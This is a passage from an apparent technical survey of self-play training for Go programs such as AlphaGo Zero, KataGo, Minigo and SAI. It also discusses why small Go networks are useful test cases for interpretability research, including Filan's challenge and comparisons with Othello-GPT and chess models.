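The experiments on 9×9 Go used a small network of six layers and 256 channels to compare MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game for the search, with a Gumbel version. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. All the networks used 800 simulations per move in the strength tests, so the result applies to training with few simulations, not to playing with few.

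When generating games was the bottleneck, reducing the search from 200 simulations to 16 made training steps about 11 times faster, and reducing it to 4 made them about 24 times faster. There is less to gain with larger budgets. On the 19×19 board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded ordinary MuZero.

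## Running the self-play training loop

In AlphaGo Zero's training loop, the best network so far plays games against itself while a second copy trains on the stored games. A match then decides whether the trained copy takes over. Silver and colleagues specify the loop closely enough to write it in a few lines, with p for the policy head's probabilities and v for the value head's prediction:

```
best    = a network with random weights
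learner = a copy of best

repeat:
    play 25,000 games of best against itself
        in each position s:
            π = search policy after 1,600 simulations
            store s and π, then choose a move from the visit counts
        when the game ends:
            store z with every position of the game
            (+1 if the player to move there won, −1 if not)

    repeat 1,000 times:
        draw 2,048 positions at random from the last 500,000 games
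        adjust learner so that p moves towards π and v towards z

    play 400 games of learner against best
        if learner wins more than 55%, best = a copy of learner
```

A game ends when both players pass, when one resigns, or after 722 moves, which is twice the number of points on a 19×19 board. White won the earlier 5×5 example by 14.5 to 14, so every position with White to move would get z = +1 and every position with Black to move would get z = −1, even those in which Black was ahead.

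DeepMind ran the three parts at the same time on separate machines, so the numbers above do not determine how many games each checkpoint learns from. The first run produced 4.9 million games and 700 checkpoints, or about 7,000 new games per checkpoint.

### How a random network gets started

With random weights, the policy head's probabilities and the value head's predictions are almost useless to the search. The only reliable information comes from simulations that reach the end of a game, where the program uses the actual result.

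Suppose White has passed on a 5×5 board and Black is ahead. If Black also passes, the game ends and Black wins, so the pass has a value of +1. The untrained value head rates the positions after all other moves at around 0. With 26 equally likely moves and an exploration constant of 1.5, an untried move scores 0.58 after 100 visits, so once the search has tried the pass, it spends nearly all its remaining simulations on it. If Black is behind, passing returns −1 and the search avoids it. In both cases, π is better than the policy head's output, and the network improves when trained on it. A search that starts a move or two earlier can then rely on the network's evaluation of these final positions.

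*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero trained at Facebook. The researchers measured how often its moves matched those of a stronger network, and found that moves 61–120 and 121–180 improved at almost the same rate. They had expected endgame moves to improve first and opening moves last. Moves 1–60 did lag behind, but they traced the lag to overfitting early in the run. One likely reason learning did not proceed backwards from the endgame is that z labels every position from the first game onwards, so the value head can learn about early positions without first learning about later ones.

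The loop is a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and using the evaluation to improve it. Here the search improves the policy, and the results of games played with search evaluate it. Training then teaches the network to predict both the search's move choices and the game results. If a game is small enough to store every position in a table, exact policy iteration never makes the policy worse. AlphaGo Zero has no such guarantee, because a search can be wrong, a single game is a noisy measure of a position, and the network fits its targets only approximately.

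### The loss

Training reduces the following loss, averaged over the positions in a batch:

```
loss = (z − v)²  −  Σ π(a) × log p(a)  +  c × (sum of squared weights)
```

The last term, with c = 0.0001, penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual games. We can work out the other two terms for the three-move search example, where the visits were 10, 6 and 1. Suppose the value head predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win.

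| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search policy π | 0.588 | 0.353 | 0.059 |
| Policy head p | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| −π × log p | 0.300 | 0.425 | 0.135 |

The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the policy term is 0.861. Training can reduce the policy term by only about 0.0145, because the target π is spread over three moves and the term would still be 0.846 if p matched π exactly.

That small difference still determines how the network is updated. With a softmax output, the gradient of the policy term with respect to each logit is p − π, which is 0.012 for A, −0.053 for B and 0.041 for C. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so it raises B, lowers C and barely changes A.

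The result depends on which temperature the program uses for the stored π. After move 30, AlphaGo Zero plays its most visited move, but Tian and colleagues found it unclear whether the training target also changes at that point. If it did, the target here would be 100% for A, and training would lower the probability of B, the move with the higher average value. ELF OpenGo uses each move's share of the visits as the target for the whole game.

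The value term also has a minimum above zero. If players win 60% of games from a given kind of position, the best possible prediction is 0.2, and the term still averages 0.96. A good network can therefore have a high loss, and a sudden fall can be a warning sign.

### AlphaGo Zero's two training runs

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Duration | about 3 days | about 40 days |
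| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The first network overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. In the match, AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and AlphaGo Lee ran on 48. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, was a harder opponent. It had the same architecture and training method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used handcrafted features.

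AlphaGo Zero could play on four TPUs, but training it took many more. The AlphaGo Zero paper does not give the hardware used for self-play. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* estimates it from the published figures. Playing 5 million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds per move, comes to about 6,000 days of computing, which would take around 2,000 TPUs to finish in three days.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on amateur games from the KGS Go server. It was stronger at first, but the self-play version beat it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54.3% correct against 49.0%, but it was worse at predicting who won those games. Its error was 0.207 against 0.177, where always answering "even" would give 0.25. Part of that gap may be because the researchers gave the value term of the loss only a hundredth of its usual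 weight to stop the human-trained network from overfitting.

The self-play games show the order in which AlphaGo Zero learned Go concepts. After three hours, it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed life and death, influence and territory, and by 70 hours they involved several battles at once and a complicated ko. It learned ladders only much later, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

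### Safeguards against bad training data

The network produces its own training data, so an error can feed back into the next round of games. AlphaGo Zero's loop has several protections against this.

The rules of Go are the same in all eight orientations of the board (four rotations and their mirror images), but a convolution filter can respond differently to each one. AlphaGo Zero trained on every orientation, which gave it eight times as much data and stopped it from learning a pattern in only one orientation. Minigo, an independent replication by Go enthusiasts with computing resources from Google, skipped this step in one 19×19 run. According to *Results*, the project's log, the network gave very different values to rotated copies of the same board. The team suspected that poor shuffling of the training data also contributed.

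The window of 500,000 games prevents overfitting. Positions from one game look alike and share the same result, so a network that trains on only a few recent games can memorise who won them. But a window that is too long keeps games by much weaker networks. Training also depends on the supply of new games. ELF OpenGo generated about 13 games for every training batch, compared with 7 for AlphaGo Zero, and Tian and colleagues found that training worked less well when the ratio fell well below 10.

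The promotion match keeps a bad checkpoint from generating the next games. Promotion requires more than 220 wins in 400 games, and a checkpoint no better than its opponent has only about a 2% chance of reaching that. The match also rejects some real improvements. A checkpoint that is 35 Elo stronger has a true winning rate of 55%, so it fails about half the time.

Resignation saves computing time and keeps the data from filling up with positions that are already decided. But if the network wrongly evaluates a position as lost, it resigns, the game is recorded as a loss, and training pushes its evaluations lower still. AlphaGo Zero therefore disables resignation in 10% of its games and uses those games to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations are in games the player could have won.

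Both replications had trouble with resignation. ELF OpenGo's network overrated White early on, so Black resigned too soon and the games became less varied. The value loss dipped, which looked like progress. The program corrected the imbalance by sampling equal numbers of Black and White wins. Minigo at first played only 5% of games to the end, then 20%, and finally 10%. The team says it made the last change because the extra games were long and contributed too many positions in which the winner was obvious. In a separate test, flipping the result of 5% of training examples raised the value error dramatically.

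### What AlphaZero dropped

AlphaZero removed the symmetry augmentation and stopped rotating positions during search, because the method had to work for chess and shogi, which lack Go's symmetries. It also removed the promotion match between the best network and a challenger. Instead, it trains a single network continuously and always uses the latest weights for self-play.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that the Go version passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours of training. The 2017 preprint gave eight hours. After 13 days and 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, the Go version won 61% of its games against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of batches.

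This shows that the two safeguards are not necessary, but AlphaZero had 5,000 TPUs for self-play and generated about 30 games per batch, or some 21 million in total, more than four times as many as in AlphaGo Zero's first run. On one GPU, where games are scarce, the extra orientations are still worth having because they require almost no extra computation.

The case for removing the match is stronger. Tian and colleagues trained an AlphaGo Zero–style network and an AlphaZero-style network, each with five blocks and 64 channels, for 12 hours, and the AlphaZero-style network won 100–0. However, this result reflects time lost to waiting more than the effect of the match itself, because their AlphaGo Zero mode also discarded unfinished games whenever a new network arrived, and switching to the AlphaZero mode made self-play more than five times faster.

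### What ELF OpenGo and Minigo found difficult

ELF OpenGo's main run used 2,000 GPUs for self-play and took 16 days. It produced 20 million games and a 20-block network. Tian and colleagues judge that the network was superhuman after nine days. An earlier prototype beat four top-30 professionals 20–0, but the team had changed its code during training, so nobody can reproduce it. The final network won about 60% of its games against the prototype. Wu estimates that KataGo later learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo.

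Later checkpoints were often weaker than earlier ones, and these swings in strength did not shrink when the researchers lowered the learning rate, the factor that sets how far each step moves the weights. A common way of tracking progress, playing each checkpoint only against the one before it, would have hidden this because the Elo gains add up to a steadily rising curve. A tournament among all the checkpoints showed a decline between batches 300,000 and 400,000. Anyone who wants to compare the internals of different checkpoints should therefore measure each one's strength.

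Batch normalisation caused problems in both projects. In ELF OpenGo, the stored averages that the network uses during play lagged behind the changing weights, which made it play worse. The researchers fixed this by recalculating the averages over 50 batches after every 1,000 training batches.

Minigo's first run, on a 9×9 board in 2017, had the normalisation entirely wrong and several other errors, but its play still improved rapidly towards a reasonable human level. The team took this as a warning that improvement on a small board is weak evidence that the code is correct. A later 9×9 run with better monitoring reached professional strength in about a week.

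On the full board, Minigo needed many more attempts. Cutting the learning rate in one run improved the network sharply, but it then lost almost all of that gain, and its value head ended up worse than chance on held-out games. In another run, the value error fell well below the expected 0.6, again because of overfitting. The project eventually succeeded, and *Minigo* (2019) reports a ten-day run on 800 TPUs whose network played evenly with ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

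One of Minigo's most important fixes was to change the starting value of untried moves, which is 0 in the AlphaGo Zero paper. When Minigo used 0, the losing side's search became too broad and the winning side's narrowed to a single move. The rate of mistaken resignations swung out of control, and the team stopped the run after three days. The team later learned from a forum for the chess program Leela Chess Zero that AlphaGo Zero had started untried moves as losses. After Minigo did the same, it searched single lines much more deeply and became dramatically stronger.

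The change also produced the first Minigo version that could read ladders consistently. ELF OpenGo never read them consistently. Tian and colleagues tested it on 100 ladder positions throughout training, and its error rate fluctuated, rose after each cut in the learning rate, and never reached zero. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. They suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases. Minigo's improvement suggests that the search was part of the problem, but it doesn't rule out their explanation, because a deeper search can play a ladder correctly even if the network's own predictions are still wrong.

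### Training without tree search

Two methods published in 2026 remove tree search from training.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a 19×19 program called QZero for five months on seven consumer GPUs. QZero's network has a trunk the same size as that of AlphaGo Zero's smaller network, but it has no normalisation layers and only one output head. That head gives every move a value, and moves with higher values get higher probabilities. The target for a move's value is its reward, which is zero until the game ends, minus the network's estimate of the next position's value to the opponent. A bonus for spreading probability over several moves encourages exploration.

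This makes the first signal harder to get, because early targets come mostly from a random network. In three attempts, the outputs collapsed to a single value and never recovered. Liu and Wang then added an "ignition" stage that trains on the final results of games, as AlphaGo Zero's value head does. All three attempts with this stage succeeded.

Without search, QZero reached 5 dan on an online platform, which Liu and Wang put at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, meaning the original AlphaGo's network playing without search, which was rated about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's raw network reached 3,055. QZero was still improving when they tested it, and it had trained on seven GPUs for five months, far less compute than ELF OpenGo used.

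In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) use a network that predicts only a position's value. Approximate value iteration (AVI) calculates a training target by trying every legal move, evaluating each resulting position once, and taking the best value for the player to move. If the three moves in the search example led to positions worth 0.10, 0.25 and −0.05 to that player, the target would be 0.25, regardless of who won the game. During self-play, the program usually picks the best move but plays at random 15% or 30% of the time, depending on the game.

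Boige and colleagues first tested AVI on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where perfect solvers can check every value. AVI's values were more accurate than those of the team's own AlphaZero, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move, and all 20 training runs on each game were stable. In matches against the 512-simulation AlphaZero, AVI looked only one move ahead, using at most 49 network evaluations per move. It lost narrowly at Connect Four and won about 69% of its Hex games.

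AVI's stability is surprising because it also learns from its own estimates. Boige and colleagues suggest that errors partly cancel because the value changes sign with each turn. But QZero's targets also change sign each turn, and its first three attempts failed, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Game length may matter too. A 7×7 Hex game lasts at most 49 moves, while a game between random players on a 19×19 Go board can last hundreds.

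On 9×9 Go, AVI with one move of look-ahead improved steadily over five runs but remained weaker than MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program that used 200 simulations per move. However, MiniZero played better with the same number of simulations when Boige and colleagues replaced its value predictions with AVI's and kept its search and policy head. This combination has to run two networks on each position, so they treat it as a test of AVI's values and not as a practical player.

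## Choosing a Go network as a test case for interpretability

Anyone who trains a Go network with one of these methods chooses the rules, board size, komi, inputs, network size and random seed, and can keep every checkpoint and training game. Go's rules are also simple enough that a short program can compute many facts about a position exactly. For both reasons, a Go network is a good test of whether an interpretability method gives correct answers.

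### What a researcher can control and check

Researchers can train Go networks that differ in only one setting, such as the random seed. If five 9×9 networks trained from different seeds all develop a channel that marks stones in atari, the channel probably reflects something about Go. If only one does, the channel may be an accident of that network's starting weights.

A single network can cover several conditions too. Wu trained KataGo on a random mix of board sizes, komi values and rules on ko and suicide, so a researcher can keep the stones fixed, change only the komi and see which activations change. Researchers can also choose the starting positions for self-play. *Updates and a New Run*, published by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, describes a version of KataGo trained to analyse one famously hard Go problem. Many of its self-play games started from positions in earlier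 human attempts to solve the problem, but the network never received the moves or evaluations that people believed to be right. The same method could expose a network to far more ladders than normal games would.

Researchers can use checkpoints saved during training to see when a concept appears in a network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's chess network at every depth and at many stages of training. The concept of the bishop pair (still having both bishops) was clearest in the middle to late layers, and only very late in training. AlphaZero had seen no human games, so it cannot have learned the concept by imitating people.

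A short program can count a group's liberties by following its connected stones, settle a simple ladder by playing out the forced moves, and score a finished game point by point. Before the game ends, though, the final owner of a point depends on how both sides play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) estimates ownership using a KataGo output trained to predict it, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. Leela Zero has no such output, so the researchers had it play out each position 200 times, scored the results by Tromp-Taylor rules and averaged them. The scoring was exact, but the average depended on how well Leela Zero played. Exact labels for the best move exist only on very small boards and in some endgames, where *Analysing KataGo* (2024) compares KataGo with a perfect solver.

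An exact label can also describe the wrong concept. The expert player who commented on the Leela Zero ladder study expects a strong network to track how many moves a capture would really take, not the literal number of liberties. If a group has two liberties but the opponent must make a connecting move before filling one of them, the capture takes three moves. A probe for literal liberties could then do badly on a network that evaluates the fight correctly.

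Researchers can change a position by a single stone, and it stays legal as long as every group keeps a liberty. In the 7×7 ladder described earlier, an extra White stone at F6 lets White escape, while one at A1 doesn't affect the chase. Both boards have the same number of stones, so a difference in the network's output between them can't be due to the stone count. If the network also receives earlier positions, researchers have to add the stone to all of them, because a stone that appears only in the newest position looks like White's last move.

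### Filan's challenge

In *Challenge*, Daniel Filan (2021) asks AI safety researchers to learn everything the best Go program has learned about Go. The program has to be the current best or about as strong, though Filan offers a "silver medal" for understanding a former best. Researchers may build a program that is easier to understand if it plays as well. Someone who succeeded could predict, without testing it, how the program would respond to an opponent who mirrors its moves. They could also write a new program that plays the same way without copying the weights.

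Filan wanted a concrete task that would force researchers to work out what it means for a network to know something. In the discussion, Filan added that most interpretability research dealt with networks that "perceive", whereas Go programs also "plan". This reason for choosing Go is weaker if all the planning happens in the tree search, which people wrote and can already read.

Many of the replies to *Challenge* expressed doubt that anyone could succeed. A commenter called interstice suggested that much of the program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features. The weights would just be the numbers that happen to predict the winner best, and they might have no shorter description. Donald Hobson argued that two programs trained from different random seeds can be equally strong and still choose different moves, so nobody could work out one program's exact moves from the principles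 of Go. Filan replied that an inexact description would be enough if it captured the relevant details.

Nisan thought that no person could hold all of a good program's knowledge at once, and proposed a weaker goal, a system that could correctly explain any move or position when asked. Paul Christiano pointed out that this goal is fairly easy to meet even for a chess endgame table, a complete list of results that nobody could memorise, because the system can simply answer "position X is a win for white". That answer gives no reason, so meeting the goal may not be enough to count as understanding.

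On the Alignment Forum copy of *Challenge*, Richard Ngo objected that "know" was too poorly defined. Ngo said that, on some readings, the task resembles turning an athlete's instincts into a list of statements. Ngo also worried that several AI safety plans had come to rely on very optimistic expectations about interpretability. Filan agreed that the post probably needed rewriting and said that success would take a "massive heroic effort".

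A small Go network cannot meet the challenge because far stronger programs exist, but researchers could use one to test some of these objections. A researcher could train the 5×5 network from several seeds and measure how often the copies choose the same move. They could also write a program by hand from a proposed explanation and compare its move probabilities with the network's. If every attempt leaves a large part of the network's behaviour unexplained, that would support interstice's view.

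### General methods and the puzzle of search

Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* argues that Go is more likely than chess to reward general algorithms. In chess, a pawn on d4 and a pawn on e4 lead to quite different positions, and programs can play reasonably well with tables that give each piece a fixed value on each square. Go has only one kind of piece and a bigger board, and a network needs to recognise a group's liberties whatever its shape or location. A general algorithm is also a better target for interpretability than a long list of memorised cases, because a researcher can state it and test it on new positions.

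Du presents this as an intuition, and the evidence is mixed. Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run, and strong networks misjudge some large groups whose status could be determined by counting liberties correctly.

The argument is also weaker on small boards. If we group points that a rotation or reflection maps onto each other, a 19×19 board has 55 kinds of point, a 9×9 board has 15 and a 5×5 board has six. On 5×5, a network could learn a separate rule for each kind with little loss. It cannot memorise every position, since 25 points allow about 847 billion arrangements of stones (not all of them legal), but self-play visits only a small fraction of these. A researcher who claims to have found a general method in a 5×5 network should therefore test it on positions absent from the training games.

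Du's other argument concerns the training target. People can get some idea of what a language model has to learn by reading the text it learns to predict. A policy head has to predict the result of a long search in a single pass. It might do this by recognising familiar shapes, carrying out a limited search of its own, or both. The target also moves, because the search uses the policy head's own probabilities. Training pushes the network towards a policy that search would no longer change.

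### Which board size

| Board | Kinds of point | Blocks needed to reach across | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 6 | 2 | Best play is known | No room for a long ladder |
| 7×7 | 10 | 3 | Short ladders fit | Best play is not proved |
| 9×9 | 15 | 4 | People play it, and a strong public network exists | Little room for separate distant fights |
| 19×19 | 55 | 9 | The full game, with published findings to compare | Large networks and expensive training |

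A 5×5 board is the best place to check that a method works at all, because the network is tiny and a solver can supply the right answers. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that the largest board with a full proof is 5×5 or possibly 5×6, and that KataGo's analysis of 7×7 is a very good guess. For questions about distance, 9×9 is more useful because it has space for a ladder with the breaker at several distances.

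What researchers learn on 9×9 may not hold on 19×19. Wu trained one of KataGo's ordinary networks for several more months on 9×9 alone. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* reports that the resulting network still runs on 19×19 but judges positions there much less accurately, and seems to have lost some important joseki (standard sequences of moves in the corners). Playing well on 9×9 evidently does not require all the knowledge that the full board does. It depends less on planning across several corners, or on weighing a ko in one corner against threats in another. The networks from before and after this extra training are still a useful pair for studying what changes inside a network when it specialises.

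### Leela Zero or KataGo

Leela Zero is the better choice for studying how a network detects ladders or counts liberties, because KataGo receives this information as input. *A new run of KataGo released* describes an input plane that marks all stones the opponent can capture by repeated atari, both now and over the last two turns. KataGo should therefore never misjudge a direct ladder.

KataGo is stronger than Leela Zero and is still in development, whereas the Leela Zero project stopped in 2021. KataGo also comes in several sizes. Wu's main run began with a network of 6 blocks of 96 channels and moved up through three larger sizes, the last with 20 blocks of 256 channels. Each new size was trained on the same data as the one before. The networks and training data are public, so researchers can study how a representation changes as a network grows.

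Wu added a training target to KataGo for the final owner of every point, because a win or loss gives the network no direct information about which part of the board it misjudged. With this target, a mistake in one corner produces a correction for that corner. The target also gives researchers a map of predicted territory to check other methods against. But because Wu trained KataGo to represent territory, finding that concept in the trunk is unsurprising. The same finding in Leela Zero would show that a network can develop the concept from moves and results alone.

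### A public network or a new one

Researchers who use a public network don't have to train their own, and other people can repeat their experiments on the same weights. But the network's designers have already fixed the inputs and targets, and files a researcher needs may be missing. For example, nitishpandey04 published the code for the 5×5 network but only one set of weights, so anyone who wants to see when a concept first appeared has to retrain it.

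Training a new network allows controlled comparisons, such as between the same design with and without a liberty plane. Wu reports that several people have used KataGo's code to train networks to strong amateur level on a single GPU within days. However, a home-made network may play badly because of a bug, and the researcher may then explain the bug instead of learned Go skill. It is sensible to develop a method on a small purpose-trained network first, then try it on Leela Zero, which has published results for comparison.

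### Othello, chess and language models

The best-known alternative is Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line.

| Model | Parameters | Input | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 Go network | 314,466 | Board | Self-play with search |
| Leela Zero's largest network | 47 million | Last eight boards | Self-play with search |
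| Othello-GPT | 25.3 million | List of moves | Random legal games |
| Maia-3 (chess) | 5 million | Board | Human games |
| GPT-2 small (language) | 117 million | Text | Web pages |

Othello-GPT was given only lists of moves, never the board, so any representation of the board inside it must be learned. It was trained on 20 million random games of at most 60 moves each, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained linear probes to read each square from the activations. The probes were about 75% accurate when labelling squares as black, white or empty, but accuracy rose to 99.5% in the later layers when the labels were "mine", "yours" or empty. AlphaGo Zero's designers built this second scheme into its inputs, so finding it in a Go network would be trivial.

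In the same study, Hazineh and colleagues found that a one-layer model with a single attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time, and that probes could read the board from it. But editing that information did not change the model's predictions accordingly, whereas it did in a four-layer model. A Go network chosen to be as small as possible could likewise contain a concept that it does not use. Researchers also use smaller boards in Othello. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studies a transformer that predicts legal moves on a 6×6 board.

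Othello-GPT is a good test of whether a method can recover a hidden board, but it cannot show how a network represents good play, because it learned from random moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) left strategy out of its Othello tests for this reason. The paper used exact yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether a black disc is on a given square, to score sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Its chess tests also included strategic facts, such as whether a piece is pinned.

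Chess has exact rules and strong networks, and much more has been published on it than on Go. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a chess network's features in words and then tests the descriptions as rules written in code. When a feature was active, its rule nearly always held, but some features stayed inactive in many positions where their rules also held, so those rules were too broad. Go's advantages over chess are its uniform pieces, its adjustable board size and, in Leela Zero, a network that has to work out ladders for itself.

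Most interpretability researchers ultimately want to understand language models, which are also the hardest systems to check. No program can list every correct fact about a paragraph, and changing one word may alter its meaning in several ways. Leela Zero's largest network has about 40% as many parameters as GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by current standards.

### What may not carry over

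Most language models are transformers, and methods for studying their attention cannot be applied to a purely convolutional network such as Leela Zero. Some Go networks do have attention. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a 19×19 example in which, at the move that starts an escape, the network's attention falls on three threatened stones and the distant stone they can connect to. This closely matches how players see a ladder, but the researchers selected the position and did not test whether the network's move depends on that attention. KataGo's new transformers are much stronger, but a researcher studying ladders in them would still have to account for the ready-made ladder information in their input.

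A finding about one game may also fail to hold elsewhere. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) found that early and late layers of Othello-GPT represent different aspects of the game, and left open whether other games and language models show the same pattern. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recommends testing methods on small rule-learning tasks before using them on larger agents. It found clear features in an agent that had to discover a hidden sorting rule, but did not test larger agents. Failure on a small task is more informative than success. If a method gives a wrong account of a 5×5 Go network, where the answer can be checked, researchers have little reason to trust it on a language model.

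Exact labels cover only concepts that someone has already defined. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, suggest that as networks surpass human ability, their representations may match human ideas less and less. The strongest Go networks already play better than people, so some of what they compute may have no name in Go, and a probe for liberties or ladders would miss it.

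## Training on a small board and checking the play

A researcher needs to know how well a network plays before trying to explain what it has learned. Training on a small board takes little compute, but an unsuitable komi or a scoring bug can make a weak network look strong.

### Scaling the settings down

SAI is a modified version of Leela Zero that predicts the score as well as the winner. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, tested it on a 7×7 board and estimated how much less computation self-play needs on smaller boards. If the new width is a fraction r of the old one, the number of legal moves and the length of a game both scale with r², the number of residual blocks with r, and the number of simulations perhaps with r⁴. Multiplying these factors, they expected self-play to speed up by a factor of at least 1/r⁹, which is about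 8,000 for 7×7 and about 800 for 9×9, compared with the full 19×19 board.

| | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 | 19×19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible moves, including pass | 26 | 50 | 82 | 362 |
| Game length, scaled from 250 moves | 17 | 34 | 56 | 250 |
| Simulations, scaled from 3,200 | 15 | 59 | 161 | 3,200 |
| Noise α by KataGo's rule | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Average random opening moves by KataGo's rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
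| Fair komi | 25 | 9 (not proved) | 7 (SAI's estimate) | unknown |

The simulation row is the least reliable. On 7×7, Morandin and colleagues tried 40, 100 and 250 simulations and found 250 much better, although the rule suggests about 60. Their networks had only three residual blocks, the fewest that can carry information across the board.

Fair komi is the value at which perfect play ends in a draw. On 5×5, Black can take the whole board, so fair komi is 25 and no half-point komi gives an even game. Black needs all 25 points to win at 24.5 komi and cannot win at 25.5.

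An uneven komi also affects what the network learns. Morandin and colleagues used 9.5 on 7×7, which gives White the win. Once a network played almost perfectly as White, its play as Black got randomly worse, because during training it kept trying tricks that might win a lost game. They therefore judged each network's strength only by its games as White. A komi of 7.5 or 8.5 gives Black the win instead, and the resulting play seemed less subtle.

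### How KataGo reduced the cost of training

KataGo's main run took 19 days on about 27 GPUs. To measure the contribution of each method, Wu repeated the first two days or so with one method removed at a time:

| Method removed | Elo lost | Training saved by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 190 | 1.65× |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 161 | 1.55× |
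| Playout cap randomization | 87 | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30× |
| Forced visits and target pruning | 53 | 1.25× |

A factor of 1.65 means that training without the method took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The factors multiply to about 9.1. Wu measured strength only in 19×19 games, so estimates of how much each method helps on 9×9 are partly judgement.

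KataGo predicts the owner of every point and the final score as well as the winner. Each finished 9×9 game supplies 81 ownership labels in addition to one result, so training on these extra predictions should still help on the small board.

Global pooling uses board-wide averages and maximums to adjust some channels at every point, so the network's choice of move in one corner can depend on a ko in another, or on who is ahead. It probably helps less on 9×9, where four ordinary blocks can already carry information across the board. Researchers also have another path to trace, because information no longer travels only between neighbouring points.

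The Go-specific inputs include liberties, ladders and areas that are certainly safe. They should speed up learning on any board with room for a ladder. Wu found that leaving them out requires up to 55% more training, which is reasonable if the study is about liberties or ladders.

Playout cap randomization addresses a conflict between training the value head and training the policy head, which also exists on a small board. The value head learns from one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, while the policy head benefits from long searches because short ones hardly change the prior. KataGo initially searched 600 positions on a random quarter of turns and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the turns with the long search. This averages 225 positions per turn, so the compute needed to search 600 every turn produces about 2.7 times as many games and two-thirds as many policy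 examples. The method outperformed every fixed search size that Wu tried, from 100 to 600.

KataGo also trains its network to predict the opponent's next move, as a second policy target. It never uses this prediction to play, but learning it makes overfitting less likely. The technique does not depend on board size.

The forced visits described earlier help the search examine moves suggested by noise. A 9×9 board has at most 82 possible moves, compared with 362 on 19×19, so ordinary search misses fewer of them and forced visits may help less.

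Some independent evidence supports two of these methods, playout cap randomization and forced visits with pruning. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) added them to Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that starts many self-play games from stored positions. Each made Go-Exploit learn more efficiently, though the paper calls this evidence "not definitive".

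KataGo also saved computing time by starting with its 6-block network, which reached strong amateur level in 18 hours. The next network, with 10 blocks and 128 channels, reached strong professional level after 42 hours in total. Both ratings are for play with search.

### SAI on 7×7 and 9×9

SAI's value head produces two numbers, α and β. α is the expected lead on the board, in points, for the player to move. β measures how certain that lead is. The program calculates the probability of winning from them:

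```
P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (α + k)))
```

Here k is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black. On an empty 7×7 board, SAI's networks estimated α at about 9 and β at more than 2. With β = 2, Black's chance of winning is 95% at a komi of 7.5 and 27% at a komi of 9.5.

One game gives only a win or a loss at one komi, and many combinations of α and β would fit that result. SAI therefore restarts some games from a mid-game position, with the komi changed so that the network's predicted chance of winning is 50%. Results at different komi values let the network learn both numbers. Near the end of a 7×7 game, α was typically within half a point of the true margin.

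The 7×7 runs used three personal computers, and most took less than a week. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 250,000 games were enough for almost perfect play. The networks' openings matched the ones professionals believe are best, and adding more than three blocks did not improve the networks.

The same paper describes two 9×9 runs on two PCs with entry-level GPUs. The first started with 4 blocks of 128 channels and 100 simulations per move, and grew to 8 blocks of 160 channels and 850 simulations. It played about 1.5 million games and evaluated 25 billion positions, 50 times as many as the 7×7 runs needed. The second run used 12 blocks of 256 channels throughout.

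SAI beat a professional player and, while giving away six extra points, another player of professional level. Morandin and colleagues call it superhuman, which is plausible, but the claim rests on few games against people. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, SAI receives each group's last liberty as an input, so it is a poor choice for studying how a network detects atari.

### The 5×5 network and its handicap experiment

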